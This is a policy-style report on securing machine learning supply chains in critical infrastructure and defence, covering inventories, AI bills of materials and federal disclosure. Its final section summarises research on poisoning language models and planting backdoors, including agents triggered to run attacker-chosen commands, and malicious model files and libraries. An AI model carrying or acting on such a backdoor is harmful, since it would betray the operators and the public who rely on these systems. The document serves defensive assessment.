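# Security of machine learning supply chains in critical infrastructure and national security institutions

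## The components, the sectors and the ways a supply chain is compromised

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Electricity companies use it to forecast demand, banks to flag suspicious payments, hospitals to sort scans, and armed forces to pick out objects in satellite pictures. Very few of these organisations build their systems from scratch. They start from data someone else collected, a model someone else trained and code thousands of strangers wrote, or they rent the finished product over a network. A system's machine learning supply chain is all the outside parties and components on which it depends, including the suppliers of its suppliers. An attacker who compromises one of them could harm the power company or army that uses the system.

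### From data to working system

A machine learning component is a dataset, trained model, code library or hosted model service that a developer uses to build a machine learning system. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives ImageNet as an example of training data. ImageNet contains more than 14 million pictures that people labelled by hand and sorted into over 20,000 categories. Few could afford to repeat that work, so developers take ImageNet and add only the pictures their task needs.

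Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which can be billions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels. Once someone has paid for this training, others can download the pretrained model and train it a little further on a smaller set of their own data, which is called transfer learning. Engineers do this work with libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for preparing data and adjusting parameters. A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, so the operator sends inputs over a network and gets outputs back without downloading the model.

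Lohn describes a hypothetical language-processing system. Its developer gets text from CrowdTangle, a Facebook service, and a pretrained model and a library from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and datasets made by others. Much of the code comes from Microsoft's GitHub, and Amazon's cloud delivers the models. The Hugging Face code relies on two more libraries, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. Almost a thousand people had contributed to Hugging Face alone by 2021, and Lohn thought it virtually impossible for a developer to identify who had shaped each part of such a system.

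Reading a machine learning system's code is not enough to predict what the system will do. The system can be written as y = f(x, θ), where x is the input (a scan, a payment, a sentence), y is the output and θ stands for the parameters. The code fixes f, the sequence of arithmetic. Training fixes θ, which determines most of what an assessor wants to know about the system's behaviour. Lohn recounts that in 2016 Google's engineers found that machine learning let them cut the code of Google Translate from 500,000 lines to 500 while making the translations more accurate. A reviewer could read those 500 lines in an afternoon and still not know how the system will translate a given sentence. Reading the 2.5 million lines of TensorFlow that the code relies on would not tell them either.

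A paper from about 2022 by the counterintelligence center of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, draws the same contrast. In ordinary software the code explains every outcome, whereas in machine learning a small change to a photograph of a panda can lead a model to label it a gibbon with high confidence, and researchers do not agree on why. An assessor therefore has to rely on two incomplete substitutes for reading the code: the component's provenance, meaning the record of where it came from and who changed it, and tests of how it behaves.

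### Five forms of compromise

A compromise is a deliberate, hidden change to a component, or the seizure of the channel that delivers it.

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. In Lohn's simplest example, a data collector paid by a foreign intelligence service relabels pictures of fighter jets as passenger jets. Such a crude swap may be easy to catch, but subtler changes are harder to find, especially in large datasets.

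A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the notation above, the attacker supplies parameters θ′ for which f(x, θ′) agrees with f(x, θ) on ordinary inputs but differs on inputs that contain the trigger. A good score on a test set is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the test would have to include the trigger to reveal the backdoor, and only the attacker knows the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, with access to the parameters, by changing them directly.

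A model file can also carry malicious code. Some file formats used to share models can hold instructions that the computer executes when someone opens the file. The attacker's program then runs on the operator's machine, while the model itself may work normally. This looks like the most preventable of the five, because developers can use formats that store only the parameters. According to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand release of joint guidance from security agencies of eight countries, these formats rarely have significant drawbacks. However, an attacker can still hide pieces of malware among the parameters, which ordinary antivirus software may not scan.

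A tampered library is a code package that an attacker has altered, or a counterfeit whose name differs from the real one by a letter or two. Libraries also depend on other libraries. TensorFlow and most of its rivals use NumPy for arithmetic, so a vulnerability in NumPy affects every system built on any of these libraries. Many such vulnerabilities are accidental and so fall outside the definition of compromise, although an attacker can exploit them just as well.

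Anyone who controls the computers of a hosted model's supplier can alter the model between one request and the next, and the operator has no file to inspect. The supplier can also withdraw the service, or a government can compel it to do so. Lohn notes, for example, that the US Treasury forced GitHub to restrict access in countries under sanctions. Withdrawal happens openly, which stretches the definition of compromise, but it belongs here because the operator still loses the function.

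A standard defence against someone switching files in transit is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. If the operator's hash matches the publisher's, the two files are the same. In 2021 Lohn found that machine learning libraries generally did not check hashes, and that those that did often relied on MD5, which attackers had been able to defeat for 15 years. NCSC-NZ and its partners point out that even a sound hash only verifies the file against its source, so it cannot reveal changes that someone made before publication.

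The same guidance covers two dangers that are not compromises in this sense. They are data that is biased or of poor quality although nobody meant harm, and evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Evasion is still linked to the supply chain. The ODNI paper cites research showing that an input which fools one model often fools another, even one of a different design, so an attacker who knows which public model an operator started from may be able to practise on that model.

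### Critical infrastructure and national security institutions

US law defines critical infrastructure as the systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Private companies own most of it. Each sector has a federal department or agency, called the sector risk management agency, that leads on security. The table follows the assignments in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

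| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
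| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture with the Department of Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

The government has since paused work on implementing that memorandum, but the 16 sectors remain in use. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a July report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, lists the same ones. Britain has 13 sectors and lists space, defence and data centres separately. Data centres have been listed separately since 2024, according to the UK government's *Data centres*. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) covers eleven sectors, including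 space and parts of public administration, and leaves national security and defence to the member states.

No official list defines "national security institutions", so the term here means armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the contractors that build and run systems for them. In the United States, many of their computers are legally classed as "national security systems", a category that includes networks that hold classified information or run military and intelligence operations. A presidential policy of June 2026 made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for these systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

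National security institutions depend on the civilian sectors. The Department of Defense's *DOD Support to National Security Memorandum 22* lists energy, communications, transport, water and the defence industry as services the department relies on to operate. A military base whose own software is uncompromised still depends on the local utility for electricity.

### Exposure and risk

A function's exposure is how far it would be affected if an outside component were compromised, regardless of how likely that is. Suppose a water utility uses two outside models. One comes from a supplier with strict controls and sets the chlorine dose without human approval. The other is an anonymous upload from a model hub, a public site from which anyone can download models. It drafts replies to billing questions on a computer with no connection to the plant, and a clerk reads each reply before sending it.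 The dosing function has the higher exposure, even though the billing model is more likely to be compromised.

Risk combines exposure with the likelihood of compromise and the harm that would follow. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise bases the level of risk on the magnitude of harm and the probability of the event, and found that none of the US sector assessments it examined measured risk this way. Likelihood is hard to estimate because it depends on attackers' plans and abilities, which a water utility cannot observe. Exposure depends mostly on how the utility has connected its own systems, which an operator can check, and the findings remain valid when news about attackers changes.

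### Where the concern came from

Lohn's brief of June 2021 did much to shape how policymakers understand the subject. It divides what developers share into datasets, pretrained models and libraries, and argues that capable governments will exploit the habit of trusting all three without checking them. Lohn supports this argument with precedents from ordinary software. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers used the supply chain to get into many American companies and government agencies. Heartbleed, an accidental flaw that became public in 2014, was in an encryption tool that a handful of volunteers maintained, and it left at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites vulnerable.

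Lohn acknowledged that it was uncertain how far the precedent carries over, and that the risks were hard to gauge but likely to be significant. Given that uncertainty, the brief advises the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to list the data, models and libraries that critical systems use most often, because engineers have time to examine only the most important components. Lohn considered a repository of versions known to be good even more important.

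The advice is sensible, but frequency of use is a rough guide to importance. A library used in a thousand office chatbots may matter less than one used in a single dosing controller. Official lists of critical assets also tend to grow when nobody has set a criterion for inclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the National Asset Database, which the Department of Homeland Security began after the attacks of September 2001, grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. By then it included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear plants.

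The counterintelligence paper sees less need for anything new. It argues that existing frameworks for managing supply chain risk are adequate if people apply them differently to machine learning. It says they must allow for the fact that nobody programs a model in the ordinary way, treat data as a critical part of the supply chain, and consider how much of the work organisations outsource. The frameworks do seem adequate, but an assessor may find nobody who can supply the information they require, a difficulty the paper perhaps underestimates. By the paper's own account, judging a model takes deep knowledge of its provenance: how its makers trained it, on what data, and who had access. Lohn had already observed that people who share a model do not always share the data, and could pass off a clean dataset as the one they used.

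Official guidance nonetheless takes the same approach. Australia's cyber security agency revised its earlier guide with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The joint guide, dated March 2026, treats machine learning as one part of an organisation's wider supply chain work and says that the usual precautions for new software still apply. It names five kinds of component: training data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Hardware is not a machine learning component in the sense used here, and the agencies themselves say that most of its risks mirror those of conventional computing equipment. For most of the risks it describes, the guide includes a question to ask suppliers, such as how they know that nobody has tampered with the training data. It also tells organisations to require an AI bill of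 materials, a structured list of what an AI system contains. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the revisions, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), shows that the partners added advice on quarantining outside data before use and testing whether models perform as expected.

The guide is written for individual organisations and leaves each to set priorities from its own risk assessment. It has no scale that a regulator could use to judge whether hospitals are worse placed than power companies.

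### The order of an assessment

An assessor who has to make that comparison can work in six steps.

1. List the outside components behind each important function, with their versions and origins. Nobody can rate a component that nobody has written down.
2. Judge how each could be compromised. For a dataset the worry is poisoning; for a downloaded model, a backdoor or malicious code in the file; for a library, tampering; for a hosted model, whoever controls the supplier's computers. In each case the assessor asks who could have changed the component before it reached the operator.
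3. Rate exposure, on a scale that means the same thing in a bank as in a waterworks. Much depends on whether a person or an independent control would catch a bad output in time.
4. Look for shared suppliers by comparing the lists of different operators. Ten utilities with moderate exposure are a graver matter if all ten depend on the same pretrained model, because one compromise could then cause a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once.
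5. Test the components, starting where exposure is highest. Testing comes this late because it is slow and costly, and the earlier steps show where to spend the effort.
6. Combine the results across the sector, giving more weight to operators that more people depend on, and state how much of the sector supplied no information at all.

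## Listing the outside components an operator depends on

An operator can build this list by starting with the functions that must not fail and tracing the files and services behind them. Starting from a catalogue of AI systems is quicker, but it tends to miss products that nobody bought as AI. For example, AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a register drawn from US government disclosures, includes a federal prison service entry for an automated medicine cabinet, which few people would think to name as an AI system.

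### From functions to components

The assessor first lists the operator's functions, which many operators have already recorded in their emergency plans. For a water utility, these would include disinfecting the water and maintaining pressure. Under each function, the assessor notes the decisions that keep it going, such as how much chlorine to add, and who or what makes them.

The assessor then identifies every system that feeds those decisions and checks whether any part of it uses machine learning. Purchasing records are a poor guide because a supplier can add a model to an existing product in a routine update, and the invoice will still list the product as "scheduling software". Release notes, settings pages and the night-shift staff who use the product are better sources.

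To trace a system's outside components, an assessor asks four questions. Which model does the system use, and was it made from an earlier one? What data was each model trained on? Which libraries load and run the model? Whose computers does it run on? The answers usually lead to other companies, and the assessor asks the same questions about them. NCSC-NZ and its partners tell organisations to identify distributors, retailers and subcontractors as well as manufacturers. The assessor stops on reaching something the operator made itself, or a party that cannot or will not answer, and records where the tracing ended and why.

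### What an AI bill of materials records

Software makers already do part of this work in a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a short set of fields and discusses how hard each is to fill. Friedman led the US government's work on software bills of materials, so he is not a neutral judge of their value, but he and Leiserson are frank about the difficulties.

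| Field | What it records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Which model or dataset this is | Names repeat and get shortened; a dataset that changes constantly needs a date instead |
| Identifier or location | A registry number or download address | A model may have several |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the exact file | Hard to compute for very large or scattered datasets |
| Supplier | Who handed the component over | Little |
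| Origin of a model, creator of a dataset | Who first made it | A dataset may have no single creator |
| Lineage | The earlier models or datasets it derives from | Blurred by merging and heavy retraining |
| Data origin and country | Where the underlying data came from | Often unavailable, and often many countries at once |
| Processing history | How people cleaned, filtered and added to the data | No agreed way to describe it; later holders may know nothing |
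| Sensitivity and licence | Who may see and use it | No common scheme for sensitivity |
| Supporting documents | Descriptions and test reports from the maker | Programs may not be able to read them |

Working out who could have altered a model requires knowing both its supplier and its origin. Suppose a university trains a model, a stranger uploads a copy to a model hub, and a vendor downloads that copy. The university is the origin and the hub is the supplier, but either the stranger or the hub could have changed the file before the vendor received it.

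The official lists are weaker on this point. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) in July with partners from over a dozen countries. That document replaced the "supplier" field with "producer" because people disagreed about whether distributors counted as suppliers. The list from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cyber agencies of seven large democracies, also has a field for a model's producer but none for whoever delivered it. It puts lineage inside a general description of the model, where a program comparing thousands of lists could easily miss it.

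These official lists set out what a bill of materials should contain. Two formats are in wide use for writing the entries so that another organisation's software can read them.

| Document | What it is | Coverage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | A file format from the Linux Foundation, also an ISO standard | Can describe models, datasets, provenance and lineage; this part is still developing |
| CycloneDX | A file format from the OWASP Foundation, also an Ecma standard | Much the same, with a different approach to encoding |
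| CISA, July 2026 | 17 fields for any software: nine about the list itself, eight about each component | No fields specific to AI |
| G7, May 2026 | 50 elements in seven groups, from models and datasets to infrastructure and security | Broad, but voluntary |
| Friedman and Leiserson, June 2026 | 21 fields for officials to consider, on top of a full software list | Models and datasets only |

The choice of format matters little to an operator, and CISA advises accepting any that is widely used, but the choice of fields matters more. Friedman and Leiserson, who count 48 elements in the G7 list, object that a list the G7 calls "not mandatory" cannot serve as a minimum standard, and that an entry such as "security controls" is too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way. Their objections seem right, but the G7 element describing how data flows through the system is worth borrowing.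 It includes calls to outside services, so it could reveal a hosted model that a list of files would miss. An operator writing to a vendor today could reasonably ask for the shorter list plus that element.

European law may make the answers easier to get. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. The EU's AI Act does not require an AI bill of materials, but *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests the G7 list could help companies meet some of their duties under the Act.

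### What such a list cannot show

The largest gap is training data. Many of the biggest commercial developers treat their data and their models' lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson point out that these fields will therefore often be empty for the models that most people use, but they would keep the fields and have suppliers mark the gap. CISA also expects whoever compiles a list to say whether missing information is unknown or withheld. This helps buyers, who may be able to see withheld information under a confidentiality agreement.

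A list can also look complete when it isn't. A digital signature proves who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is complete. CISA allows authors to omit files that are not code, so a supplier who took that literally could leave out the model's parameters.

A component list describes what a system was built from, not the web pages, tools and other services that an AI agent may use while it runs. A supplier can also change a hosted model after the list arrives. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a field for how much a system decides on its own, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but chose not to. The operator therefore has to add its own column recording which function each component supports and who, if anyone, checks the output.

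### How far flagged models spread

The best evidence that a model's lineage matters comes from *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). The study started from 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a database run by the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. A flag means that a scanner found something dangerous, such as a file format that can run code when the file is opened, but it does not prove that anyone planted an attack.

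The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the exact name of each model and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 projects. They also followed the tags that people on Hugging Face use to declare what they built a model from. According to these tags, 136 of the flagged models were the base for 419 others, only 43 of which were flagged themselves. In addition, 1,239 small public applications on Hugging Face referred to a flagged model, and 111 of the GitHub projects published a total of 185 software packages, mostly ready-to-run bundles.

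For example, one model for judging the sentiment of a text had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 projects and 82 applications. Other people had trained 24 models from it, and only four of those had moved to a safer file format. An operator that ran one of the other 20 and looked up only that model's name would probably find no warning.

The second half of the study examined how developers load these models. The researchers took 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, and replaced each flagged name with a marker. They converted the code into graphs of its data and control flow, then used an algorithm to find the most common patterns around the marker. None of these patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. Looking more closely at five widely used libraries, they found 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that left the code open to the flaw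 for which the model was flagged. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or disabled a protection that the library offered.

Nguyen and colleagues consider their counts of use a likely lower bound, since searching code for model names misses models that a program picks up from a settings file or an outside download. It is less clear that the counts understate use in working systems, because the most-referenced model was one that Hugging Face keeps for testing, and public code surely includes many exercises and abandoned projects. The study also gives no total for projects that use any model, so readers cannot work out what share of developers are affected. The sample included no utility's or hospital's own systems. For an assessor, the study is useful because it shows that a warning about a model often fails to reach the people who build on it.

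### The US federal inventories

The closest thing to a large-scale public inventory comes from the US government, which requires its agencies to report every year how they use AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to include AI embedded in other products as well as stand-alone systems, and AI that contractors built as well as their own.

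The rules leave out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a national security system, so the institutions with perhaps the most to lose have no comparable public list. Most basic and applied research is also exempt. Agencies may report 20 common commercial uses collectively, unless a use counts as high-impact, which roughly means that an important decision is based mainly on the AI's output. Most of the 20 are harmless, like booking travel, but they include writing code and managing the security controls of information systems. A compromised tool in either role could reach many other systems.

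According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025. The total reflects how agencies report their uses more than how much they use AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes a spokeswoman who attributed the increase to changed reporting requirements.

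The inventories contain little about suppliers. OMB's form has fields for the vendor's name, whether the agency bought or built the system, and a description of the training data. It has no fields for the base model, the model's version, the libraries or the hosting. The inventories show that a policy tool at the Social Security Administration came from "Microsoft / OpenAI", but not which model it runs.

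Agencies often leave even these fields blank. AI Analytics found the vendor field filled in for only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that most entries omit how the agency got the system. Of the roughly 1,600 that include this information, about 63% involved contractors, as did 72% of those in full operation. GAO had earlier told fifteen agencies to add required information to their inventories.

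The entry for Mobile Fortify, a face recognition tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), is an example of a good answer. According to the entry, the Japanese company NEC supplies the technology to a sister agency, Customs and Border Protection, through which ICE gets access. ICE has no contract with NEC, so a search of its own contracts would not have found the company.

### A worked example: an electricity demand forecaster

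In this invented example, a regional electricity company buys a program that predicts demand for each of the next 48 hours, and its control room uses the forecast to decide how much power to buy. The company's records show one supplier. After the vendor answers the assessor's questions, the list looks like this.

| Component (invented) | Supplier | Version | Who could alter it | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
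| Forecasting program and its tuned model | The vendor | 4.2, March 2026 | The vendor's engineers | Whether other customers' data went into the tuning |
| Base model, an open-weight model for time series | A university group, through a model hub | "The 2025 release", no hash | Anyone with access to the group's account; the hub's staff | The exact file |
| Base model's training data | The university group, from public sources | None given | The group; whoever published the sources | Most of the sources |
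| Past demand from smart meters | The company's metering contractor | 2019 to 2025 | The contractor; the company's data staff | What the contractor corrected before 2022 |
| Weather forecasts | A commercial weather service | Live feed | The weather service and its own suppliers | Whether a machine learning model makes them, and whose |
| 43 code libraries | Open-source projects, through a package site | All listed, with hashes | The projects' maintainers; the package site | Nothing important |
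| Cloud hosting | A large cloud company, on the vendor's account | Changes continually | The cloud company; the vendor's administrators | Which subcontractors have access |
| Written summary of each forecast | A company that hosts a language model | "Latest" | That company, at any time | Model version; training data (withheld) |

The vendor did not mention the language model in its first reply. The assessor learned of it from the notes to a software update, which described the model's summaries as a convenience. They are more than that if control room staff read them instead of the figures.

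Some of the gaps are easy to close. The vendor still has the base model file, so it can compute a hash and send it the same day. It should include the download date, because later changes on the hub cannot affect the vendor's copy unless it downloads the model again. A small electricity company would have to negotiate for information about the language model's training data, and it will probably not get it. The university group kept no full record of the sources of the base model's data, so the company cannot obtain one through any contract. The company should treat that gap as permanent and rely on tests of how the model behaves.

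### Signs of a bad inventory

An assessor who receives a finished list can check its quality before relying on it. Some warning signs are visible without any access to the systems:

- The supplier field contains something other than a supplier. In the federal register the FBI's licence plate readers come from "AI Service Provider", and an environmental monitoring system at a national laboratory has "Python", a programming language, as its vendor.
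- Every trail ends at the company that sent the invoice.
- Nothing is marked unknown. Tracing a real system almost always runs into a gap somewhere, so a list without any suggests guesswork.
- The version of a downloaded model is "latest". A file on a disk has definite contents, and someone could have recorded them.
- Entries have no lasting identifier, so nobody can follow a system from one year to the next. FedScoop found this fault at some federal agencies.

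### Asking, scanning and contracts

Asking vendors takes little effort and can begin immediately, starting with the questions in the joint guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners. However, the operator has to rely on the vendor to know the answers and give them honestly.

Scanning means running software over the operator's own machines to find model files and libraries, and comparing the results with the vendor's list. It can catch components the vendor forgot to list. But it only works where the operator can read the files, so a hosted model shows up at most as traffic to an outside address. Searching code for model names can also miss models. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers often pass the name through variables or helper functions, so it may be far from the line that loads the model.

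Contracts have the most force but take the longest. Friedman and Leiserson offer wording that requires a contractor to keep an inventory of all software, models, datasets, tools and services in the AI systems it supplies, good enough to assess a newly discovered flaw promptly. If the buyer gets a copy and later finds a component missing from it, the omission may itself be a breach of contract. If the vendor doesn't share the inventory, the buyer has to trust the vendor's word, as the memo concedes. Such terms have precedents. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of third-party components in custom software. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), federal agencies had until March 2026 to add terms on a different subject, political neutrality, to their purchasing rules for large language models.

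Most operators can sensibly start by asking every vendor and scanning whatever runs on their own machines, then add a disclosure requirement to each contract as it comes up for renewal. Waiting for renewal is harder to justify when a hosted model supports a function that must not fail, because scanning can reveal so little about the model. A small utility has little power over a large supplier, but several utilities that buy the same product could ask for the same terms together.

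## How data, models and code have been compromised

Attackers have put malicious code into libraries that machine learning developers install and into model files on public hubs. The evidence for poisoned web-scale datasets and for backdoors hidden in a model's parameters comes almost entirely from experiments. An experiment can show that an attack works under certain conditions, but the likelihood of a real attack also depends on whether anyone has the motive and access to carry it out. Assessors should therefore record whether each likelihood rating is based on real attacks or experiments.

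### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of malicious samples needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they need more text. The team came mainly from Anthropic, an AI company; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models; and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

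"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment in which 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, were trained from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, it would have taken about 155,000 documents.

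The pattern was similar when researchers gave existing models a little extra training, as an operator might. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and that backdoor slowly weakened with further training on clean text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the gibberish result does not prove 250 documents could teach one of the largest models to steal data.

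In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data in the later stages that turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived those stages and made an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. With a thousandth of the text poisoned, one kind of trigger worked on most test prompts in the largest model and another worked on about a tenth, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for a backdoor that produces gibberish, the weaker trigger worked on little more than 1% of prompts. Tests on clean inputs showed no sign of the backdoor.

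Clean training can also remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it should refuse. With about 90 poisoned examples out of 24,500, it worked on over 90% of prompts containing the trigger. Further training on clean pairs of better and worse answers stopped it from working. The same kind of training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor. One likely reason is that the pairs teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly contradicts a backdoor for complying with them but has little to do with one for running a command. If so, an operator cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor unless that training covers the hidden behaviour.

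All these experiments assume that the attacker can get documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle in its own account of the 250-document result. It points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make the page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to tamper with training data. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the listed addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. The second method uses Wikipedia, which copies its articles on a predictable schedule. Someone who edits an article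 just before it is copied can get false text into the dataset, even if a moderator reverses the edit minutes later.

That price is now out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six adopted hashes that reveal when a picture has changed. However, checking hashes also rejects pictures that someone has only resized. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, although criminals already buy expired domain names for other purposes, such as spreading malware.

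When a power company trains a public model further on its own records, the dataset is small and the people who could poison it are the company's staff and contractors. Souly and colleagues note that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who collect such data, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the public web. An assessor can at least find out who has permission to edit the records.

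### Model files that run code

Python's pickle format can run code when someone opens a file. It saves an object as steps that the computer carries out to rebuild it, and an attacker can add malicious steps. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared how five widely used libraries save and load models.

| Library | Format or setting | Can opening the file run an attacker's code? |
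|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Full model, in pickle | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch | Parameters only | A restricted loader blocks it; the model's code must come from elsewhere |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow | Training checkpoint | It holds only parameters; the model's code must come from elsewhere |
| Keras | Current format, "safe mode" on | The setting blocks untrusted code, but researchers found flaws in it |
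| Keras | "Safe mode" off, or the older HDF5 format | Yes, by design |
| scikit-learn | Pickle and two similar formats | Yes, by design |
| scikit-learn | Skops | Only if the user approves the untrusted parts |
| scikit-learn | ONNX | The format allows only a fixed set of operations |
| XGBoost | JSON | The file holds no executable code |
| XGBoost | Pickle | Yes, by design |

Digregorio and colleagues also looked for flaws in settings and formats advertised as secure ways to share a complete model. They found six previously unreported flaws, each of which let a file run arbitrary code. Their survey of practitioners suggests that labels such as "safe mode" lead people to trust these settings too much. Loading only the parameters is safer, but the operator then has to get the model's code separately and check it too.

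Attackers have exploited this weakness in pickle by publishing malicious models on Hugging Face. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models there in early 2024. A year later, other researchers were still finding models that exploited the same weakness. Smith and Ingram work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory for nuclear weapons and other national security research.

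These counts do not reliably show how common malicious files are. The 100 files recognised as malicious are a tiny fraction of the more than 2.1 million models that Hugging Face hosted by the time of Digregorio and colleagues' study, but the count misses any that nobody examined or recognised. The flagged models that Nguyen, Le and Babar traced do not give a reliable rate either, because a flag does not prove an attack. Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, which probably stops the crudest attempts. An assessor can reasonably conclude that malicious files turn up regularly and that any one download is very unlikely to be malicious.

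Attacks on model parameters are known mostly from laboratory experiments. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which researchers edited a model's parameters directly to change its behaviour. In others, researchers exploited compression, which rounds a model's numbers so that it fits on a small device. A model can behave normally at full size but misbehave once compressed. Operators who run compressed models on cameras and sensors in the field could therefore miss an attack if they test only the full-size version.

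### Tampered libraries

The PyTorch compromise of late 2022 is the clearest case of attackers reaching machine learning developers through a library. PyTorch's maintainers publish a test version every night, which at the time relied on torchtriton, a package from their own site. An attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to the Python Package Index, a public site that supplies much of the world's Python code. The standard installation tool gave that site priority, so people who installed the test version could get the attacker's package.

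According to Smith and Ingram, the malicious package collected usernames, network addresses, system files and the contents of the user's home directory, and sent them to the attacker. It also took environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords and access keys. The victims' models could have kept working normally after the theft. The stolen keys might still matter to an operator downstream, because anyone holding them may be able to replace the developer's published models.

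A later attack hit LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call many companies' hosted language models in the same way. It also involved a package on the Python Package Index, and *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that attackers now target the tools of language model developers. A library like LiteLLM often handles the access keys for every hosted model its user pays for, so a compromise could expose several suppliers' services at once. An operator that finds LiteLLM in an inventory should compare its installed versions with the project's notice and replace any keys that an affected version could have read.

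Researchers have also found vulnerabilities before any attacker was known to have exploited them. Smith and Ingram describe faulty settings in TensorFlow's build system that could have let an attacker publish malicious releases. Because so many systems are built on TensorFlow, that would have been much more serious than a counterfeit package with few users.

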